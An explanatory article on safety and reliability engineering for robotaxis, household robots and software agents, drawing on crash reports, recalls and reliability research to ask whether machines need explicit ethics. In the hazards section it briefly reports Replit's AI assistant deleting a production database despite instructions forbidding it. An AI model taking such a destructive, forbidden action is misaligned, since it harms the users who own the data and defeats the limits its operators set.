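# Safety and reliability engineering for autonomous robots and software agents, and whether it needs explicit ethics

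## What do autonomy, safety and reliability mean, and how did ethics enter the question?

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from causing unacceptable harm, and reliability engineering aims to make them do their job consistently. Both developed around machines that had a person close by, such as a driver, a plant operator or a clerk who read letters before they were sent. Autonomous robots, driverless vehicles and software agents (programs that pursue a task by taking actions in a computer environment, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments) do some or all of their work without that person. Their engineers have to provide the checks that the person used to make. Since the 1990s some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that part of this checking was moral, and that machines will eventually need ethical principles of their own to replace it. Others think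 ordinary limits on the machine are enough, provided that the people who set them do the moral thinking.

### Autonomy

In engineering, autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a human directing or checking each one. It does not imply free will. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route round the sofa has some autonomy, unlike a remote-controlled toy car. *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), similarly defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention.

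Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, though people often confuse the two. They grade software agents by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels, and a very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. Autonomy is therefore something people grant, and granting less of it is always an available safety measure, though it usually makes the machine less useful.

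### Hazards, risks and limits

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the swinging arm of a factory robot or a software agent's permission to delete records. There is some dispute over whether deleting records is a safety issue. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, argues that software by itself cannot be unsafe, because it releases only bits and physical harm usually requires physical energy. But her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) also counts financial and information losses as accidents, and *Safety aspects* (2014), ISO/IEC's guide for people who write standards, includes damage to property under harm. By these broader definitions, Replit's AI assistant caused an accident when it deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)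 cites the incident among recent failures.

Risk, in the classical definition, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A robot that brushes somebody's ankle every week and a robot that knocks somebody downstairs once in ten years both carry risk, though of very different kinds. How to combine the two quantities is a real choice. Rabanser and colleagues multiply them, so that an agent's safety score is

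safety = 1 − (probability of breaking a constraint) × (expected severity when it does)

where a minor breach has severity 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in four tasks out of every hundred scores 0.99. An agent that commits a serious breach in one task out of a hundred also scores 0.99. The product cannot separate them, and a customer choosing between them would surely want to know which was which. Rabanser and colleagues worry about a related problem. They leave safety out of the average that makes up their overall reliability score, because an average would bury the agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They treat any worsening in safety as a matter for hard constraints.

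Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, which never means zero risk. A kitchen knife, for example, is safe enough to sell even though it sometimes cuts fingers. People have to decide what risk is acceptable before a machine is switched on, and that decision is partly moral.

A safety constraint is a limit that the system's behaviour must satisfy, even if breaking it would improve average results. Leveson's example is an automated train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped and is aligned with a platform. Opening them a second early at every station might save passengers time on average, but it would still break the constraint. Leveson adds that the doors must open anywhere for an emergency evacuation, which conflicts with the first constraint. Engineers resolve the conflict at design time by deciding which constraint takes priority in which conditions, so the finished door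 controller does not need to represent why an evacuation matters.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers design a system to work. The term comes from automated driving. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* includes one example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. A developer who cannot demonstrate this may have to narrow the domain.

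A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its use. For the 25-mile-an-hour vehicle, it might list the hazards, explain how the design controls each one, and include supporting results from braking tests and sensor trials. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a similar "reliability case" for AI systems and stress that earlier test results may no longer apply after developers change the model, its tools or the documents it draws on.

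### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what it is meant to do, including under disturbance. A lift that reaches the right floor ten thousand times in a row, in summer and winter, is reliable. But a specification defines what the system is meant to do, and that specification may be bad.

Suppose a robot arm on an assembly line swings a steel panel at head height across a walkway. The arm is reliable, since it repeats the motion to within a fraction of a millimetre and never stalls or drops the panel. It is also unsafe, because it will badly injure anyone who steps into the walkway at the wrong moment. Better motors and more accurate joints would make the arm more reliable but no less dangerous. Reducing the danger would require changing the motion, the walkway or the access to it.

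Suppose a driverless vehicle pulls over and waits whenever its sensors return something ambiguous, such as steam from a drain or a plastic bag in the wind. The vehicle is safe as long as it stops somewhere harmless, but it is unreliable because its passengers keep missing their trains. Its engineers could make it more reliable by making it less cautious, but that might lead to a collision. Leveson describes this as a standing conflict in design between retreating to a state that protects people and continuing the task at a higher risk of an accident.

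The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, in 1999 shows that a system can be unsafe even when its parts work reliably. As the lander descended towards the planet, the deployment of its legs produced spurious signals, which engineers had expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. By Leveson's account, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact. Leveson also claims in the column that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than faulty code. That broader claim rests on one expert's reading of hundreds of accident reports, and it concerns systems whose behaviour was specified in advance. It is less clear how it applies to an agent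 whose choices are made by a large language model, because much of that agent's behaviour comes from training rather than written requirements.

Researchers use "safety" and "reliability" in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues list safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. But they leave safety out of the overall score, so their disagreement with Leveson is mostly about vocabulary.

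Leveson also points out that safety depends on where a machine is. Somebody who fires a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, endangers no one. If they fire the same gun in a crowded shopping mall, they endanger the people around them, even though the gun is just as reliable.

### One delivery robot in three places

Take an imaginary delivery robot, a waist-high box on wheels that carries parcels.

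A robot starts in a fenced part of a warehouse, where the designer's main task is to keep people away from it. Opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the motors, limits in the robot's internal map stop it from leaving its area, and only a few trained workers go inside. ISO's vocabulary calls the area whose limits the robot will not exceed a "restricted space", and the area where protective measures are active a "safeguarded space". The robot has to detect shelves and other robots, but it hardly needs to tell a person from a pallet, because the fence keeps people out. The arrangement is good but imperfect. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) noted in *Why Machine Ethics?* that industrial robots doing repetitive work had already injured and killed people.

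When the company sends the robot out onto the pavement, perception and software have to do the job of the warehouse fence. The robot must detect pedestrians and keep its speed low enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. The designer specifies the conditions it is meant to operate in, called its operational design domain, such as certain streets in daylight without ice, and has to make sure that the robot detects when it has left them. Several of the warehouse's other protections are also missing. ISO/IEC observe that employers can often reduce risk through training, procedures and protective equipment, but that this might not happen in public places or at home. Passers-by have not agreed to any risk from the robot, and some will be children who try to ride on the lid, which safety engineers call reasonably foreseeable misuse and expect a designer to plan for. Stopping is also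 less dependable as a way to prevent harm, since a robot that halts on a dropped kerb may force a wheelchair user into the road.

The last stage is a stranger's home, which the designer has never seen. There may be stairs, a crawling baby or a dog that reacts badly to wheels, and no two homes are alike, so the operational design domain becomes very hard to write. The resident may ask for things outside the original job, such as carrying medicine upstairs or letting a neighbour in. The robot's camera also films the inside of the home. The robot may even find the resident lying on the hall floor, not answering, when its next parcel is due across town. Allen and colleagues raised almost this case when they asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delayed its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to choose the setting.

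Like the pavement, the home mostly adds hazards, worsens the robot's information and reduces control over the people nearby. A few of the problems it adds look different in kind because they concern what people owe one another: whose instructions count, what the camera may keep and whether a stranger's emergency outranks a delivery. The robot may not have to consider these questions itself, because a designer can decide in advance how it should respond. For example, a rule that the robot calls the emergency services and waits when a person lies on the floor and does not respond contains no ethical term. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, grant that designers can often program safe and socially acceptable responses ahead of time, but doubt that this will still work when designers can no longer predict what the machine will do in new situations.

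Similarly, a software agent may start by writing code in a sealed test environment, then work on a company's live systems, and end up with access to a customer's inbox and bank account.

### How ethics came into it

The idea of building morality into machines reached the public through fiction. In the 1940s Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws, which required them to avoid injuring humans or letting them come to harm, to obey humans, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, recalls that the stories repeatedly showed problems with these simple rules, and that Roger Clarke, after reviewing the stories in the 1990s, thought an engineer might well conclude that laws were a poor way to design moral robots. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser introduced the field's standard term,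 "artificial moral agent", for a machine built to take moral considerations into account in its own decisions. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible.

In 2006, Allen and colleagues addressed engineers in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They argued that people can trust multipurpose machines operating away from their designers and owners only if they are confident that the machines' behaviour satisfies appropriate norms, and that this means "something more than traditional product safety". A complex machine that causes harm is no more morally to blame than a toaster that catches fire, they wrote, but this does little to protect the people it might harm. They concluded that a system meant to minimise harm must take account of harmful consequences when selecting its actions.

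That claim is plausible, but it does not yet involve ethics. A car's collision-avoidance software, for example, takes account of harmful consequences in terms of distance and speed. Allen and colleagues go further by observing that engineers often cannot predict how a complex system will act in a new situation. The argument that autonomy makes explicit ethics necessary starts from this observation.

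Wallach's own paper makes a milder claim than the one from 2006. In limited contexts, Wallach writes, sensitivity to the moral implications of different actions is an extension of the engineer's existing concern with mechanisms for safe control. This suggests that an engineer who kept improving a control system would gradually arrive at moral sensitivity, whereas the 2006 phrase "something more" suggests that more of the same safety engineering would not be enough. If the change is gradual, part of the dispute is about what to call the later stages.

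Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* offered a choice between building moral decision-making into autonomous robots and ceasing to develop them for an ever wider range of activities. Pan and colleagues, writing as reliability engineers twenty years after *Why Machine Ethics?*, accept that training on values can encourage good conduct in an AI agent, but they warn against treating the agent as a moral subject or as the control responsible for its conduct. They would specify its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted network account. Robertson, Abbas and colleagues (2019) take a position between these two in *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots*. Working on medical devices such as a swallowable camera capsule, they ask designers to match a robot's autonomy to its ability to recognise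 ethical implications, either by improving the ability or by reducing the autonomy.

A machine represents ethics explicitly when its program or model encodes ethical categories or principles and the machine uses them to choose its actions. Ethics is implicit when designers ensure acceptable behaviour through the machine's design, without giving it ethical categories to use.

Winfield and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, divide the field in much the same way. A fixed speed limit near people would be implicit ethics in the delivery robot, however much moral thought its designers put into choosing it. A planner that chose between routes by comparing how fairly they spread risk among passers-by would be using an explicit representation of ethics.

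The dispute therefore contains two separate questions, which are how much autonomy adds to the engineer's work and whether any of that added work calls for building ethics into the machine. Someone could think that autonomy adds a great deal of work but that none of it calls for machine ethics.

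## What new safety problems does a robot bring when no human supervises it?

Road vehicles offer the best evidence, because robotaxis (driverless taxis) have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public streets, and recall notices, police reports and video document their failures. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, used such failures to identify four duties that pass from the human driver to the machine. The machine must cope with an open world, where nobody can list all the objects and events in advance, and it must enforce its own operating limits. It must also fit into road traffic, a social system that nobody designed as a whole, and stay within legal and ethical limits even where crossing them might reduce total harm.

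Safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen propose redefining safety as meeting a set of constraints. They accept that remote staff can take back some of the driver's work, but only as an interim measure, because a company cannot run a very large fleet if the cars keep needing a person's help.

### An open world

Developers usually look for hazards before release by driving test miles, recording what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating until the remaining risk seems acceptable. This works well if a modest number of fairly common hazards cause most of the risk, but badly if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the risk comes from a huge number of different hazards, each very rare.

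Road testing can miss most kinds of dangerous situation if each kind is rare, as a example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once every 1,000 miles on average. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each turns up once in 100,000 miles. A test fleet that drives ten million miles will meet each kind about 100 times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds instead, the car still meets a dangerous situation every 1,000 miles, but each kind turns up only once in 100 million miles. Ten million test miles will then expose fewer than 10,000 kinds. After engineers fix every problem they saw, the car will still meet an unfixed one about every 1,100 miles. Even 100 million test miles would miss more than a third of the kinds. Koopman and Widen conclude that developers must expect gaps at release and keep finding and fixing hazards for as long as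 the vehicle is in use.

One such rare situation arose in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, involving a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from reports Cruise had commissioned. The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light, and a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

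The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 miles per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. If the robotaxi had braked at that moment, it would have avoided her. But it sent its first braking command only a quarter of a second before impact, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian, so the car began to pull over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with her feet and lower legs in view of a side camera. It stopped when a wheel slipped against her body and the software registered a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within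 five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

Better engineering could have prevented the dragging without any ethical terms. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided it. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact, and they may have been right that nobody could have planned for this exact sequence. But a rule against moving after a collision until someone has confirmed where everybody is would work without anyone predicting the sequence, which makes broad precautions like this one of the better ways to handle a heavy tail of rare events.

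The drawback of this precaution is that the car blocks a lane while it waits. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. Weighing a traffic jam against the chance that somebody is under the car is a moral judgment, but an easy one, and designers can make it once for the whole fleet. The industry has not fully learned this lesson. In a May 2025 post, Koopman described a Zoox robotaxi that moved after colliding with an e-scooter rider and nearly repeated the Cruise accident.

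### What the crash rates cover

A robot can have a good average safety record and still, on rare occasions, fail terribly, and the averages are now very good. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

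Waymo takes its own figures from crash reports that the federal regulator requires. For the human figures it uses police crash records and mileage data from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, it also raises the human rate for those crashes. Without that correction the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. Waymo acknowledges other gaps, such as lacking the mileage data to compare driving at the same time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. These weaknesses look too small to explain the difference. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which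 found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road.

The comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle. A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance, or drives past a school bus while a child is crossing, is not counted unless it also crashes. The crash rates are therefore strong evidence about everyday driving but weak evidence about the other three duties.

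### Enforcing its own limits

A designer can specify that a robotaxi should not enter deep water or a closed road, but the car has to detect when it has reached either. This is easy when the limit is a line on a map or a time of day, but much harder when detection depends on a perception system that learned from examples.

Koopman and Widen give the example of training data that contains too few people in yellow clothing. The resulting system might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It would then treat the road as ordinary and empty, and raise no alarm. To detect that it had left its operational design domain, the software would need some measurement that distinguished this scene from familiar ones, and nothing in its training marked yellow clothing as important. They add that the same weakness might lead a car to treat the yellow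 tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic.

Waymo's recent trouble with roadworks seems to be of this kind. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) describes a recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, after the software several times failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo had already paused its freeway service to improve the cars' performance. In November, after service had resumed, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could demonstrate a fix. An ethical principle about protecting road workers would not have kept the cars out, because the software could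 not have applied it without first recognising the work zone.

A robot may also recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. A rule to stop short of such water would have prevented this. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and used weather-related controls to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. People took this job back while engineers worked on getting the car to stop for such water itself.

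### Fitting into traffic, and the trouble with stopping

A robot that reaches its limits usually stops. But a stopped car, like the delivery robot on the dropped kerb, can be a hazard to other people even if it hasn't hit anything.

By August 2023 San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, but the incidents delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency. Koopman and Widen doubt that a vehicle's designers could analyse every such effect on the rest of the city, so they would rather impose simple constraints on behaviour. A robotaxi might have to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if the robotaxi's software estimates no risk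 of a collision. Another constraint might keep robotaxis off any road where one has already got stuck. Rules like these would probably have prevented many of the 74 incidents without using any ethical terms.

Stopping causes more trouble when many cars do it at once. In August 2023 a concert overloaded the mobile network in part of San Francisco, and a line of Cruise robotaxis stopped on a street unrelated to the concert. Koopman and Widen asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or power.

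One problem is that driverless cars can ask for human help faster than remote staff can give it. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests for confirmation formed a backlog. Cars then sat waiting on streets that were already jammed. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the local fleet at about 1,000, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

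The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), found that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS also pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others, a jam that is hard to clear if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

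Each request for confirmation was a reasonable precaution, but the system failed because one event triggered so many of them at once. Reliability engineering has familiar remedies for this kind of problem, including more staff in reserve, a time limit on waiting and a fallback for when nobody answers. Waymo said it had introduced the checks in its early days and would now send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

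Waiting for a human would have spared the pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise crash much of her injury, but during the 2025 power cut it held up an ambulance. Stopping, pulling over and asking for help are each unsafe in some situations, so designers have to specify when a car should do each. A car that may have hit somebody should wait for as long as it takes, but one at a dark traffic signal could go ahead under the four-way-stop rule after a short delay, or park out of the way.

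A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, estimates that 80 to 100 cars stopped on the city's main roads. It blames a lost connection to the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. Several following cars ran into the stationary ones, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because the emergency button brought no help. Police said nobody was injured, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cause is uncertain, and the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường* carried an unconfirmed claim that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop to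 collect data.

If the lost connection was the cause, the remedy is to keep enough driving ability on board for the car to leave the lane by itself. A Chinese national standard, in final draft since June 2026, would require automated vehicles to respond sensibly without remote help when communications fail.

### Legal and ethical limits

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the arm was still extended. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a new release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus would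 sometimes calculate that it was holding the bus up and move off to clear the way, overriding the rule that protects children. No collisions resulted, but the cars received 12 citations, and Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

The remedy was to give staying put priority over getting out of the way. Leveson's train doors have the same kind of solution, in which engineers decide in advance which constraint takes priority. Someone who favours explicit ethics could reply that a car that represented the reason for the rule, namely that children may be crossing, would never have broken it to spare a bus a few seconds of delay. That may be true, but a fixed order of priority achieves the same result and is easier to test.

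The violations continued after the recall, and at least one had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human worker. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading.

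Austin's school district had reported 19 violations before that one. In one of them, according to The Robot Report, a student was still in the road. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

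Other limits are harder to express as rules for one car. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject it. Waymo's cars had only seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93, but the objection still applies to any system that shifts risk onto one group.

Of the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. No single car could have corrected this concentration, since each trip through the district may have been acceptable on its own. The company chooses where to test, and the regulator can restrict it. A cap on test miles in each district would contain no ethical term, but setting it would still require moral reasoning, which people who can see the pattern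 across the whole fleet should do.

### Homes, and robots that fall over

*Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports a talk in which Koopman extended these concerns from cars to other machines, including household robots, whose safety he said everyone is struggling to design and evaluate. The heavy tail of rare situations is probably worse indoors because homes vary so much. A home robot also lacks the prepared maps and traffic code that make a robotaxi's job manageable. Stopping is no more reliably safe in a home than on the road. A robot that freezes in a doorway could trap someone during a fire, and one that freezes while lifting a disabled person out of bed would leave that person suspended.

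A more basic difficulty is that humanoid robots are hard to stop safely. Most factory arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, so an emergency stop can cut the power. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres, although the floor and the robot's frame would absorb part of that. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because a robot that goes rigid in mid-stride still topples.

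One alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot crouches or sits before its motors switch off. But this takes a second or two, and it depends on the same battery, sensors and software whose failure may be the reason for stopping. Engineers could give the balance system its own backup, or cut power to the arms while the legs keep working, which would help somebody whose hand is caught in the robot's grip. A wide wheeled base would also make the robot less likely to fall, but it couldn't climb stairs. These are ordinary engineering choices, and none requires the robot to represent why falling on someone is bad for them.

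## What new reliability problems does a software agent bring when no human checks its work?

A software agent is easier to stop than a humanoid robot, but people may take longer to notice that it needs stopping. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle 200 refund requests a day, and the agent gets 90% of them right. If the agent drafts the replies and a clerk reads each one before sending, the clerk corrects about 20 drafts a day, which is much less work than writing 200. If the agent sends the replies and moves the money itself, about 20 customers a day get the wrong answer or the wrong amount, and the shop will probably hear only from those it underpaid.

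Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They think coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes because humans review the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the research, *New Paper*, suggests that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, the refund agent would make one mistake every five days. The range is a judgment rather than a measurement, and a business with lower stakes, such as a sock shop, could accept a lower rate.

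### The arithmetic of long tasks

Most tasks consist of many steps, such as opening a file, running a command and reading the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then pⁿ. For 70 steps at 99% each,

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

so the agent fails about half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length of task at which the success rate falls to s:

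n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Small gains in accuracy therefore make much longer tasks possible. But high reliability is still hard to achieve, because an agent can make only about one mistake in 7,000 steps if it is to complete a 70-step task 99% of the time.

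The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks and records how long people need for them. He found that the data fitted fairly well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. On that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. An agent that succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

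Real agents violate both assumptions behind the formula. Their errors are not independent, because one misunderstanding can make every later step wrong. An agent that mistakes prices in yen for prices in dollars will get every total based on them wrong, even if it adds correctly.

Earlier errors can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first turn right, but even the best openly available model tested had made an error in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn. Planting wrong totals earlier in the conversation led the models to make more mistakes later. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer largely avoided this effect.

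Agents can correct some of their own errors. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and fix the line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by older and newer models, and found the newer ones much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. But an agent can recover only if it finds out about the mistake and the step can be undone. If it sends a payment to the wrong account, it may get no error message and have no way to reverse the transfer.

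Researchers disagree about how these departures from the simple formula balance out. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton and concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. (In statistics, a hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment. "Hazard" here does not mean a source of harm.) Zhao (2026) replied in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data cannot support this conclusion because tasks differ in difficulty.

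Suppose a hypothetical agent never fails at half of its tasks, and has a 10% chance of failing in each minute at the other half. In the first minute, 5% of all runs fail. After 20 minutes, most runs of the riskier tasks have already failed, so only about 1% of the remaining runs fail in the next minute. The failure rate among runs still going has dropped by about four-fifths, although no task has become safer.

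Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. When Zhao did this with METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. Five of the strongest models in one data set showed some evidence against a flat or falling rate, but this evidence depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

The dispute matters most to someone who wants to run an agent unsupervised. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain". The alternative is to test the agent on the job itself, but it would have to succeed about 300 times in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

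### Failing the same tasks or different ones

Two agents with the same success rate can need very different supervision. Suppose both handle 90% of refund requests correctly. One always fails on the same 10%, such as requests involving gift cards. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any request, and may approve a request today that it would refuse tomorrow.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, find the share of runs p that succeed, and take the average over all tasks of

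(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent's success rate p is either 1 or 0 on every task, so its overall score is 1. The erratic agent's p is 0.9 on every task, so its overall score is (2p − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64.

The steady agent is easier to use safely. Once the shop has found the pattern, it can send gift-card requests to the clerk and let the agent handle the rest. With the erratic agent, the clerk would have to check everything, because a request that passed a test last week might still fail today. Repetition can help the erratic agent, though not the steady one, which would give the same wrong answer each time. If the erratic agent decided each request three times and acted on the majority, its success rate would rise from 90% to about 97%, provided the errors were independent and nothing irreversible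 happened before the vote.

An agent can be highly consistent and still fail most of the time. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes results from Rabanser and colleagues, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, because it fails so regularly. The consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The lower range of 30% to 75% in the earlier account came from a faulty formula, which gave zero to any task with mixed results. Testing each task only five times also slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency, since a few runs will sometimes agree by luck. The erratic agent in the example would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

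### What the tests found

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues group under four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources | Repeat each task and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Technical faults; changes of format; rephrased instructions | Divide accuracy under disturbance by normal accuracy |
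| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | Count tasks with broken constraints and grade the damage |

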